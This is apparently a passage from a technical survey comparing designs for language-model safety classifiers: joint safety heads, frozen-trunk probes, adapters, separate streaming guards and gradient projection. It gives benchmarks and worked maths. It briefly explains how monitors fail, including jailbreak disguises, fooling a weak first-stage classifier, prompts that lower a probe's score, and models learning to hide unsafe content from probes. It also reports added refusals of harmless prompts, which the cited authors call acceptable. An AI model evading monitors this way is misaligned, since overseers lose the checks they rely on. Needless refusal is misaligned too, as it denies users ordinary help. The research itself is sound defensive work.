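| L_gen only | 25.6 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| L_gen and safety heads | 18.5 | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| L_gen and query masking | 24.8 | 22.3 | 14.2 |
| All three losses | 17.8 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| **Harmless XSTest prompts not refused (%)** | | | |
| Before safety training | 94.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| L_gen only | 77.2 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
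| All three losses | 70.4 | 78.2 | 83.2 |

On average over six test sets, the safety heads alone removed between 28% and 34% of the harmful replies that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. A reply counts as harmful if GPT-4o gives it the worst of five scores. Query masking alone did much less. The heads had some of their largest effects on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of such requests, the 7B model's rate of harmful replies fell from 42.0% to 26.4%.

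This comes close to the experiment described earlier for isolating interference. The interference is large, and the developers wanted it. The main gap is that the table doesn't show the spread between training runs, but the results agree across three model sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Which tokens the heads read from also matters. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all tokens, including the rest of the reply, instead of only the request and restatement, the model was the least safe of the variants they tested. The danger signal seems to help most if it is strong before the model starts to comply or refuse.

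### The comparison with detached states

To check whether joint training improves the hidden state h itself, Zhou and colleagues trained another version with a stop-gradient between h and the heads. They also switched off the generation loss whenever they trained the heads, so the trunk stayed fixed. In both the 8B and 14B models, the detached heads' loss stayed roughly flat, while the heads whose gradients reached the trunk had a lower loss throughout. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that those gradients strengthen the safety signal in h.

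Training both heads through the shared state is probably the better choice, but the flat loss is weak evidence that the fixed hidden states lacked the signal. With 1,915 examples, batches of 128 and five passes through the data, the last 40% of training is only about 30 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. If the detached heads followed this schedule, they may not have had time to learn. The comparison also covers only the heads' losses, not their accuracy after longer training.

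SafeKey may change behaviour so much partly because its head learns slowly. If the head can't reduce its error quickly by changing its own weights, the trunk keeps receiving a strong gradient. A developer who trained the head first, or gave it a higher learning rate, might get equally good labels with less change in the text. Nobody seems to have tested this with SafeKey.

### The cost in refused requests

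SafeKey also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Most of the drop in answered prompts on XSTest came from ordinary safety fine-tuning, which lowered the share by 17.2, 14.2 and 10.0 percentage points at the three model sizes. The full method lowered it by another 6.8, 4.4 and 4.2 points. It adds both the safety heads and query masking, and the XSTest results don't include a model with the heads alone. The heads are the more likely cause of the extra refusals because they produced nearly all the gain in safety, but the experiment can't confirm this.

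Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals after fine-tuning to training data with too few harmless borderline cases, which leads the models to treat sensitive phrases as harmful. They attribute the further rise in refusals to SafeKey's stronger resistance to unsafe signals. They consider these refusals acceptable because borderline requests are fairly rare in real use and general ability matters more. The full method scored only 0.2 points below the control on average across tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge, although the 8B model lost 2.0 points.

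A defender of joint training could reply that adding more harmless requests on sensitive subjects, labelled "safe", would fix the problem by training the trunk to make finer distinctions. This is plausible, and it would preserve the benefit on disguised attacks. But developers would have to find the right borderline cases for every subject in advance.

### How a generation loss can improve the labels

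The generation loss may do more than protect the text. Some of the best evidence comes from reward models, which score replies according to human preferences. A reward head resembles a safety head in that it is a small layer on h with a single number as its output. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained such heads on pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other. If r₁ is the score of the preferred reply and r₂ that of the other, the reward loss is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂). They kept the LM head in place and minimised

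(1 − α)L_reward + αL_gen,

where L_gen falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable. Apart from an overall factor, this is the joint loss with a loss weight of (1 − α)/α on the reward term.

They compared three versions of a two-billion-weight Gemma model. The figures are the accuracy in picking the preferred reply, in per cent.

| Training pairs and test set | Frozen trunk | Reward loss only | Reward and generation loss |
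|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, similar data | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000, HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000, MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000, similar data | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000, HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000, MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |

HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench covers general conversation. The frozen trunk scored lowest in every row, even though its head was nonlinear. The generation loss helped most on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 pairs, training the trunk on the reward loss alone raised the HHH-Alignment score by only 1.7 points over the frozen trunk, and adding the generation loss raised it by another 8.4.

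Yang, Ding and colleagues explain this by the head's random starting weights. Early in training, a random head sends the trunk gradients that distort useful features, and the generation loss preserves those features. This gives joint training an advantage over a guard that learns from labels alone. But it also supports part of the opposing case, since it implies that a classification loss can damage the trunk when no other loss constrains it. The experiments measure how well the reward head ranks replies, so they don't show whether the LM head still writes as well as before. They also train the reward head on preference, which is a broader target than safety.

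PerceptGuard, the safety guard in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar but less consistent benefit. It screens requests that combine text, images, sound and video. Jiang, Miao and colleagues train its language trunk, LM head and two safety heads together, with a weight of one on every loss. The LM head learns to write a rationale and a verdict, but at run time the guard needs only the safety heads. Adding the loss for rationales and verdicts raised the share of attacks detected on their own benchmark from 76.2% to 82.2%.

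That benchmark contains only attacks, so a guard could raise its score there by flagging more text, whether harmful or not. On a wider set of 32 tasks, Jiang and colleagues use the classification version of F1, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms. The extra loss raised F1 from 88.60 to 89.01 for requests but lowered it from 73.39 to 72.56 for replies. Training on the type of attack, which was added later, raised the score for replies to 74.83.

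In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) go further and replace the verdict loss with a generative one. They fine-tune a model that fills in masked words to reconstruct a text given the label "safe" or "unsafe", then choose the label that makes the text easier to reconstruct. The model learns from every token instead of one label per text, which should make it harder to rely on a few telltale words. Across seven safety benchmarks outside the training data, their guard had the best average rank, even against classifiers built on stronger models. This supports the claim that modelling the text helps with labelling it, although the system has no separate safety head whose gradient could compete with the generation loss.

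### When the two losses help each other

Jiang and colleagues also prove when a generation loss helps a classifier. Let g be the gradient of the classification loss and a the gradient of the generation loss, both with respect to all the trained weights. Adding a to the update with weight μ changes the classification loss by about

−ημ(g · a),

plus an error that shrinks with the square of the step size η. The generation loss therefore helps if the dot product is positive and the step is small enough.

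In their example with a single weight, both losses are w²/2 and w starts at 1. The two gradients are identical, but adding the second lowers the classification loss further only if the step size η is below two thirds. With a larger step, the combined update overshoots zero by so much that the loss ends up higher than with the classification gradient alone.

The dot product of the two losses' gradients doesn't depend on their order, so if a small generation step lowers the safety loss, a small safety step also lowers the generation loss. The hope behind joint training is that this dot product is positive on the shared weights for most of the training. It may well be in PerceptGuard, because the text it generates explains why a request is dangerous. This is much less certain for a chatbot, whose generation data is mostly about other things.

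### What the joint systems of 2026 measure

PerceptGuard trains all the relevant parts together, but its main results measure detection. In the comparison of training losses, every version takes its answer from the safety heads and skips the written rationale. If joint training made the rationales vaguer, these scores wouldn't show it. PerceptGuard also doesn't have to answer users' questions, so it is poor evidence about avoidance in a chatbot.

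Other recent guards look similar and may work well, but they can't show how a safety head's gradient affects text generation in a general-purpose model. *HaloGuard 2.0* drops the LM head, so there is no generation to measure. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) first trains all the weights of a vision-language model to write safety judgements, then freezes the trunk and trains the classification heads separately, so safety data shapes the trunk only through a generation loss. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains labelling and the reconstruction of written reasoning together, but only in adapters, special token vectors and small pooling layers, while the trunk stays frozen.

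*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is a closer relative of SafeKey that does train a model that answers users. It adds a linear safety head to a reasoning model and trains the model's hidden states alongside ordinary safety training. To produce the labels, the developers record which requests another, already safe model refuses, train a small classifier to predict those refusals, and use the classifier to supervise the new head. "Unsafe" therefore means "likely to be refused by the already safe model". If that model needlessly refuses a question about medicines, the safety loss will push the hidden states of similar questions towards the unsafe side.

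## The case for keeping the safety gradient out of the generator

If no safety gradient reaches the generator's weights, training the safety classifier can't change what the model writes. If the training labels wrongly mark questions about medicines as unsafe, the classifier will be poor, but the model will answer those questions as it did before. This holds for any labels, any loss weight and any amount of safety training, until someone acts on the classifier's output. Supporters of joint training can argue that a trained trunk gives better labels, but a developer can train a second trunk on safety data and leave the generator alone. The dispute is then about how much extra computation good labels need.

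### What isolation guarantees

Let θ be the weights the generator uses (the trunk and the LM head) and φ the weights that only the safety classifier uses. The probability of each next token depends only on the text so far and on θ. If training on L_safe changes only φ, these probabilities stay the same for every possible text. A developer can check this by running the model with and without the classifier and comparing the logits, which should match up to rounding. After joint training, the developer would have to look for side effects subject by subject and might miss some.

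Suppose h stays fixed at (1, 0) in the earlier three-word example, so that an "unsafe" label trains only the head. The gradient of the safety loss is (s − y)h for the head's weights w and s − y for its constant b. With the same step size as before, w moves from (0, 2) to (0.25, 2) and b from 0 to 0.25. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and the safety loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, while A, B and C keep their probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When the step moved h instead, the loss fell further, to 0.31, but all three probabilities changed.

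With a frozen trunk, the generator remains identical to the original model. With a stop-gradient in a trunk that is still learning from L_gen, the generator should match a model trained at λ = 0, but the safety head can still affect the trunk through gradient clipping. Many training programs cap the overall length of the gradient so that one unusual batch can't change the weights too much. If a single cap covers all the weights, a large gradient in the safety head also shrinks the trunk's gradient. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a gradient length above 500 on the first step when the head started from ordinary random weights. That guard has no generator, but in a two-headed model with a cap of 1, a gradient that long would shrink the trunk's gradient by a factor of more than 500. Separate caps for the head and the trunk avoid the problem. A developer who picks the final version of the model by its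 safety score also lets the safety task influence the generator, although no gradient is involved.

Besides the side effects and harder updates mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues name a third drawback of training the main model to classify, which is that it complicates an already complex training process. They don't measure any of these drawbacks, and their experiments don't include a jointly trained chat model. The point about updates is convincing even without an experiment. When attackers find a new way to disguise a request, the developer of an isolated classifier can retrain it and needs to test only the classifier. Xuan and colleagues trained their head for an eight-billion-weight Llama model in under an hour on four graphics processors. If the developer retrained the trunk instead, they would have to test the whole chatbot again.

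Isolation also prevents the interference that developers want. Training with SafeKey's heads made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests, even after Zhou and colleagues removed the heads. An isolated head can't change the generator in this way, so anyone who obtains the weights and deletes the head has the original generator, with whatever safety training it already had.

Developers can isolate the gradient in several ways, listed here from the least to the most separation.

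| Design | What the classifier shares with the generator | What the program computes again for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Head or probe on a frozen trunk | The whole trunk and its hidden states | Nothing, apart from the head |
| Branch with retrained last layers | The layers below the branch | The copied layers |
| Adapter path used only for labelling | The stored weights | Every layer from the first adapter upwards |
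| Separate guard model | Only the text | The whole pass, in another network |

### A small network on the last hidden state

ShieldHead uses the first design. Xuan and colleagues never call the chat model "frozen", but they trained only 0.4% to 3.7% as many weights as full fine-tuning would, depending on the size of the head. This is consistent with training the head alone.

They wanted a score after every token, but their training data labels only whole prompts and replies. Copying the label "unsafe" to every token of an unsafe reply would also mark words such as "are" and "the" as unsafe. They therefore let the token labels change during training. For each class, the program keeps a prototype, a running average of the hidden states of the tokens that the head assigns to that class most confidently. It compares each token's h with the two prototypes P_safe and P_unsafe by computing

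q = softmax(P_safe · h, P_unsafe · h),

and then updates the token's label:

new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × q.

The factor m starts at 0.98, because the head's early judgements are unreliable, and falls to 0.5 during training. Suppose a neutral word in an unsafe reply starts with an unsafe label of 1, and the prototypes give it an unsafe probability of 0.2. With m = 0.98 the label falls only to 0.984, but with m = 0.5 it falls to 0.6. The total loss adds the loss on these soft token labels to ordinary losses on the final token of the prompt and of the reply.

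The soft labels made a modest difference. With Llama-3.1-8B as the trunk, average F1 was 76.7 on prompts and 80.0 on replies without any token loss. Adding token labels copied from the whole text lowered these scores to 75.8 and 79.7, and the soft labels raised them to 78.1 and 81.7. (Another of their tables gives 79.7 for the last figure, so small differences on replies deserve some caution.)

Xuan and colleagues' best-known results for ShieldHead use Gemma2-9B as the trunk, with an average F1 of 79.3 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on two sets of replies. The most informative comparison is with WildGuard, whose developers fine-tune the language model itself. Xuan and colleagues trained ShieldHead on part of WildGuard's training data, and they list a version of WildGuard built on the same Gemma2-9B that scored 77.1 on prompts and 82.9 on replies. A small head on an unchanged trunk therefore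 did at least as well as a guard with a retrained trunk.

Comparing ShieldHead with WildGuard isn't a clean test of what the safety gradient adds, because WildGuard writes its labels as text and is also trained to detect refusals. ShieldHead's lead on replies comes entirely from one of the two test sets, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.5 against WildGuard's 83.8. It scored lower on the other, BeaverTails, with 80.0 against 82.0. Its average scores are good for a guard, but it still makes many errors. For example, it missed 32% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests.

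The evidence for ShieldHead's token scores is weaker. Xuan and colleagues had two people label 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7 with 78.0% accuracy. But 65% of those tokens were labelled unsafe, because the annotators marked everything after the first unsafe token as unsafe. Labelling every token unsafe would have given an F1 of about 79. In one example, the head does use context, flagging "steal" in a user's request but not in a reply that says stealing is not permissible.

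The speed figures given earlier come from a Llama model, not the Gemma model with the best-known scores, but the difference in architecture is unlikely to matter much for a head this small.

### How much the head's design matters

How well a safety head performs on a frozen trunk depends heavily on the head's depth. With Llama-3.1-8B, ShieldHead's average F1 rose from 76.5 to 81.1 on prompts and from 78.7 to 83.7 on replies when the head grew from one layer to five. Enlarging the trunk helped less, as going from 2 to 27 billion weights in Gemma2 added 0.7 points on prompts and 1.0 on replies. DIRECTOR's frozen-trunk head, which did much worse than its jointly trained one, had only one layer.

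A head can also read more than the last hidden state. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* tests three probes that use every token at every layer of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. The simplest summarises each layer with a fixed average or maximum of its hidden states. The second gives each token a score tanh(w · h), turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and summarises the layer as the weighted average of its hidden states. It then combines the layer summaries in the same way. The most complex uses self-attention, so the positions exchange information before the probe summarises them. The last column gives the F1 of a separate model for comparison.

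| Training and test data | Fixed pooling | Learned weights | Self-attention | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat for both | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 82.2 (ToxicChat-T5) |
| WildGuardMix for both | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 88.9 (WildGuard) |
| Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 | 70.8 (WildGuard) |

Every probe column uses the same trunk, so a weak result from a simple head doesn't prove that the frozen states lack the necessary information. On ToxicChat, the best probe beat the simplest by 11 points when the training and test data came from the same source, and by almost 20 when the sources differed. The three kinds of probe ranked in the same order on two other trunks, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three trunks use only about three billion weights per token, so these results are weak evidence about much larger models.

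Complex probes need more computation. In the same study, the model took 26.4 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token. The probe with fixed pooling raised this to 29.7 milliseconds and the one with learned weights to 30.9. The self-attention probe, which has up to 35 million weights of its own, raised it to 40.3, an increase of about half. This was still much faster than running a separate guard first, which took 88 to 123 milliseconds in total, but the self-attention probe's overhead is larger than ShieldHead's, which is negligible. If the probe ran only once, on the prompt, the increase would be a much smaller share of the time taken to generate a long reply.

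A probe is easy to retrain, because the developer can run the frozen model once, store its hidden states and train many probes on them. The study tried about 100 configurations per dataset this way. But if the developer later fine-tunes the chat model, its hidden states change and the probe may become less accurate without anyone noticing. The developer therefore has to retest the probe on each new version of the model, and probably retrain it.

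According to the study, probes may miss new kinds of harm without any sign of failure. They may also be weakest where they are most needed, on harmful requests the model would answer. Karne (2026) finds in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that probes and separate guards both catch a smaller share of these requests than of harmful requests the model would refuse, so a probe tends to miss what the model itself fails to recognise. This weakness matters because companies now use such probes in production.

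### Anthropic's comparison of probes and retrained layers

Cunningham and colleagues compared the first two designs with separate guards of several sizes, all trained on the same data. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. Many of the prompts were disguised, for example by a cipher, another language or a template for a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). The classifiers built on the main model used a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the separate guards were smaller models from the same family.

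Their linear probes differ in how they turn a long prompt into one score:

- The mean probe averages the hidden states over all tokens and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe trains in the same way, but at run time it scores every token separately. It updates a running value by the rule new value = 0.5 × score + 0.5 × old value, and reports the highest value it reaches.
- The suffix probe appends a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the hidden state at the end of that question.

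Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains five consecutive dangerous tokens that each score 0.9, while every other token scores 0.05. The average over the whole prompt is about 0.05, roughly what it would be without the dangerous tokens. The moving average climbs to 0.87 by the fifth dangerous token. This is presumably why the mean probe did worse than the smallest guard in the comparison, while the moving-average probe did much better with weights trained in the same way.

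Cunningham and colleagues built the branch design by copying the last layers of the main model and training only the copies. They appended a question here too, and trained the copied layers to answer "harmful" or "not". The generator keeps its original last layers, and the safety gradient stops where the branch begins. Unlike a linear probe, the copied layers can compute features that the generator lacks, but only from the lower layers' output.

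The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous questions disguised in familiar and new ways, and 2,500 came from people who had managed to get harmful replies out of other models. The main measure was the share of harmful prompts caught, averaged over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives low rates more weight than the usual measure does. The computation figures below show extra computation as a percentage of the main model's.

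| Classifier | Approximate extra computation | Detection compared with separate guards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest guard (0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the guards costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the guard costing 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, and any gain from retraining more layers was smaller than the variation between training runs. All these versions performed slightly worse than a copy of the large model in which they had trained every layer. If the frozen lower layers lacked much of what the classifier needed, performance would probably have improved steadily as more layers were retrained. The lack of a clear gain suggests that the chat model already computes most of what the classifier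 needs, at least for biological weapons.

The retrained copies also did better on new attacks than their training results would suggest. On data like the training set, their loss was much higher than that of fully trained models with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues think classifiers built on the larger model generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. If they are right, this is another reason to reuse the main model's states, and it doesn't depend on joint training.

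They also put cheap classifiers in front of an expensive one. The average cost for a harmless prompt is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If a probe costing 0.1% passes on 5% of harmless prompts to a full-size classifier costing 100%, the total is 5.1%. With either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage, they cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. But a harmful prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attacker may need to fool only the weaker one.

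The classifiers read only prompts, so these results don't show how well they would score a reply as it is generated. The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were targeting Claude 3.5 models and had no access to these classifiers, so nobody has tested the classifiers under direct attack here. Cunningham and colleagues point out that probes might do worse under such an attack because they sit inside the model that the attacker is already trying to manipulate. A prompt that changes h enough to make the model comply might also lower the probe's score.

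Labelling with a branch that copies k of the main model's N layers takes roughly k/N of an extra pass over the text, and the copied layers must store their own intermediate results for earlier tokens. The appended question also takes extra time. It can't change the hidden states of the prompt, which comes before it, but the program has to remove the question before the model replies, or the reply will depend on it.

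### An adapter that the generator never uses

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's computation when switched on and leaves the original weights intact. *LoRA* (2021) describes a widely used kind, which freezes the original weights and adds a pair of small trainable matrices to each layer. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes

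Wx + BAx,

where A reduces x to a few numbers and B expands them again. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and A produces eight numbers, W holds about 16.8 million weights, and A and B together hold about 66,000. For the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times compared with retraining the whole model.

In 2024, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues used this method in *LoRA-Guard* to give one model two paths. To generate text, the program leaves the adapters off and passes h to the LM head, so the output is the same as the original chat model's. To label text, it switches the adapters on and passes the resulting hidden state to a small safety head. The safety gradient trains only the adapters and that head. The team designed it for phones and similar devices, which may not have room for a separate guard, and reported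 accuracy comparable to that of existing guards with 100 to 1,000 times fewer added weights.

That figure measures only memory, but adapters also add computation. Once an adapter changes the output of the first layer, every later layer receives a different input, so the program has to run the text through the whole network again to get a label. Scoring every token of a reply this way would roughly double the main model's computation. A developer can limit this by placing adapters only in the upper layers, which makes the design much like a branch. A full second pass may be acceptable when the operator needs a label only once per conversation.

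This design allows the safety gradient to shape features at every depth, as in joint training, but the generator stays isolated only if the program uses the correct path. If a fault leaves the adapters on while the model generates text, the generator runs with weights that the safety loss has changed. Developers also often add a LoRA adapter's BA to W after training so that the adapter takes no extra time to run. In a model with two paths, that would permanently change the generator. Comparing the generator's logits before and after safety training would reveal either mistake.

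### Separate guard models in 2026

A separate guard gives the strongest isolation, because it receives only the text and shares no weights or hidden states with the generator. Its developers can train its whole trunk on safety labels, add as much borderline data as they like and replace it without touching the generator. It still works when the generator changes, although it may classify a new model's text less accurately. But it can't use anything the larger model has already computed.

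The report on *HaloGuard 2.0* compares recent guards on six English test sets of model replies. A streaming guard checks each token as the model writes it, while the other guards check the reply once it is complete.

| Guard | Weights (billions) | Streaming | Average F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HaloGuard 2.0* | 0.8 | yes | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 / 4 / 8 | yes | 78.8 / 81.0 / 80.4 |
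| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 / 4 / 8 | no | 81.3 / 83.6 / 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | no | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | no | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 | no | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | no | 70.5 |

For this task, model size seems to matter less than training data. The best streaming guard now matches the best guards that read the whole reply. Within the Qwen3Guard family, where the streaming and full-reply versions share a developer and were trained on related data, the streaming versions scored 2.5 to 3.1 F1 points lower.

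*HaloGuard 2.0*'s top ranking warrants more caution. The comparison comes from its own developers, who copied the other guards' scores from earlier reports. They chose its decision thresholds on the same six test sets, although a check with half of each set held back gave a similar average of 83.3. They also used its errors on these sets to decide what kinds of new training text to generate. They blocked exact copies of the test items and screened for near-copies, but the test sets still influenced the guard's training, which may not be true of its competitors. The guard leads clearly on HarmBench and SafeRLHF, but it misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

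A streaming guard can get good average scores by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the reply. In the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*, about 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well from the prompt alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* tests for this with 332 pairs of replies to the same prompt, where one reply stays safe and the other turns harmful partway through. The first version of the guard flagged both replies in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, only the harmful one in 13.9%, and never only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harm began.

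They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, in which every safe reply has a harmful twin that answers the same prompt, and averaged the copy's weights with those of the original guard. This raised average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6, but the averaging undid some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of this work, the corrected copy alone detected 72.6% of mid-reply turns to harm, while the averaged model detected only 47.6%, despite its higher F1. So even training a whole trunk on safety labels doesn't guarantee that the guard learns what its developers intended. With joint training on the same first dataset, the safety gradient would have pushed the shared trunk to judge whole replies by their prompts. Isolation keeps that shortcut out of the chat model.

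A separate guard network can also slow the chatbot, but only if it takes longer to score a token than the chat model takes to generate one. On a single H100 graphics processor, *HaloGuard 2.0* takes 22.2 milliseconds to score one token of one reply, and 23.7 milliseconds to score one token in each of 64 replies at once. The developers divide the second figure by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token. Although this is close to ShieldHead's 0.4 milliseconds, each reply still waits 23.7 milliseconds for its score.

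Few of these guards are equally reliable in every language. A multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* averages an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, but only 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi, where it misses more than a fifth of the harmful replies. An isolated guard with this weakness protects Hindi speakers less well, but it doesn't change the chat model's Hindi.

### When someone acts on the label

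Isolation protects the generator's output, but users see only what is left after the operator acts on the labels. Across the six English test sets combined, *HaloGuard 2.0* flags 14.3% of safe replies. These sets contain far more sensitive material than ordinary conversation, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But a service that stops every flagged reply would still interrupt a noticeable share of harmless answers about drugs, weapons or self-harm. To a user, this would look much like a model that avoids the subject, even though the generator had written a good answer.

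The errors can also cover whole topics. In an early experiment with *HaloGuard 2.0*, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the rate of false alarms, but the share of harmful replies the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to classify whole topics as safe. Training any network on some texts can change how it classifies similar ones, so moving the classifier out of the generator doesn't prevent this problem.

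Isolation makes these errors easier to correct. An operator can read the reply that the guard stopped, compare it with the label, raise the threshold for medical questions, or send flagged replies to a slower check instead of deleting them. None of this requires retraining the chat model. If the shared trunk has learned the avoidance instead, the model may never have written a better reply for the operator to recover.

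The separation ends if the developer later uses the classifier to train the generator. Removing flagged texts from the next model's training data, or rewarding the model for replies with a low unsafe score, brings the classifier's mistakes into the generator through another loss. Rewarding low scores from a probe on the model's own states can also train the trunk to represent unsafe content in ways the probe misses, instead of training the model to avoid that content. Designs that deliberately let the label change the reply also give up part of the separation, though they can do so at a point the operator controls.

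## The case for sharing the weights and correcting the gradients

A developer can let the safety gradient train the trunk, compare it with the generation gradient at each training step, and remove only the part of one that works against the other. On this view, labelling and generation do conflict, but a program can measure and correct the conflict, so the developer doesn't need to isolate the safety gradient or give the two tasks separate weights.

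The method has a clear mathematical basis and some good results. But nearly all of those results come from training models to refuse harmful requests, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to a safety head.

### Measuring a conflict and removing it

Let g_gen and g_safe be the gradients of the generation loss and the safety loss with respect to the trunk's weights. Their cosine similarity is

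cos = (g_gen · g_safe) / (|g_gen| |g_safe|),

where |g| is the length of a gradient. The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Any negative value is a gradient conflict.

Suppose the trunk has only two weights, with g_gen = (2, 1) and g_safe = (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 + 1 = −1 and the cosine is about −0.32, so a small step on the safety loss alone would raise the generation loss. To prevent this, the program subtracts from g_safe its component along g_gen:

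g_safe′ = g_safe − [(g_gen · g_safe) / |g_gen|²] g_gen = (−1, 1) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2).

The correction is a projection. The dot product of (−0.6, 1.2) and (2, 1) is zero, so the corrected gradient is orthogonal to g_gen, and a very small step along it leaves the generation loss unchanged.

The program could also project the other gradient. Removing g_gen's component along g_safe leaves (1.5, 1.5), which is orthogonal to g_safe. The safety loss then keeps its full gradient, so safety takes priority over text generation. Anyone who uses the method has to decide which task to prioritize.

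The table shows how each choice changes the two losses for a small step, in multiples of the step size.

| Update | As a weighted sum | Change in L_gen | Change in L_safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation gradient alone | g_gen | −5 | +1 |
| Plain sum | g_gen + g_safe | −4 | −1 |
| g_safe projected | 1.2 g_gen + g_safe | −5 | −0.8 |
| g_gen projected | g_gen + 1.5 g_safe | −3.5 | −2 |
| Both projected | 1.2 g_gen + 1.5 g_safe | −4.5 | −1.8 |

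Both losses fall even with the plain sum of the gradients, so a conflict slows training on each task but does not necessarily reverse it. If the program projects g_safe, the generation loss falls as fast as it would with no safety loss.

With two tasks and one gradient for each, projection amounts to choosing new loss weights for that step. Projecting g_safe has the same effect as raising the weight of the generation loss from 1 to 1.2, so it is less surprising that a well-chosen fixed weight sometimes works as well as projection.

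Correcting the gradients only makes sense in the shared trunk, because each head receives a gradient from only one loss. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that a strict method for balancing gradients collapsed, and links the collapse to applying the method to weights that the tasks didn't share.

### Conflicts in safety training

Most measurements come from research on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own examples. This training can weaken the model's refusals, so researchers compare the gradient of the customer's task with the gradient of a loss that rewards refusing harmful requests.

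Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tracked the cosine while they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was strongly negative on harmful training examples. On maths and database code it fluctuated around zero but was mostly negative, so ordinary training data also worked against the refusals.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no such conflict on harmless data. The average cosine was 0.02 when none of the customer's examples were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and −0.16 when all of them were. By default, *SafeGrad* used a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained it to judge whether film reviews are positive. The difference in task may not explain the disagreement, because *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found negative dot products in a large share of steps when fine-tuning Llama on the same film reviews.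 However, the average cosine can be near zero even when many steps conflict, and the three papers also used different safety losses.

None of these measurements involves the gradient of a labelling head. A refusal loss and a task loss train the model to produce different words for similar prompts, whereas a labelling loss doesn't train it to produce any particular words. A labelling loss might conflict with generation much less, or mainly on a few sensitive subjects where dangerous and harmless texts look alike. The studies establish that safety training and other training can conflict in a language model, but they don't estimate how large the conflict would be in a model with two heads.

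Two of the groups came close to testing this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect toxic prompts, but they treated detection as one of the customer's tasks, and their published cosines cover only harmful examples, maths and code. Gao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to separate harmful from harmless requests, but used them only to find the neurons most associated with harmful requests. No gradient from the classifiers reached the model.

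### Projecting the task gradient to protect refusals

Zhang and colleagues give priority to safety. At each step they compute the task gradient from 64 examples and the safety gradient from a single example, in which the model declines to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, they use the task gradient unchanged. If it is negative, they arrange the gradients as matrices, use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the safety gradient is largest, and remove the task gradient's components in those directions.

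This removes more than the single projection in the example, but they found that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, ten directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient. Removing 10 to 20 directions was enough to stop nearly all harmful replies, but removing 100 or more noticeably lowered accuracy in maths.

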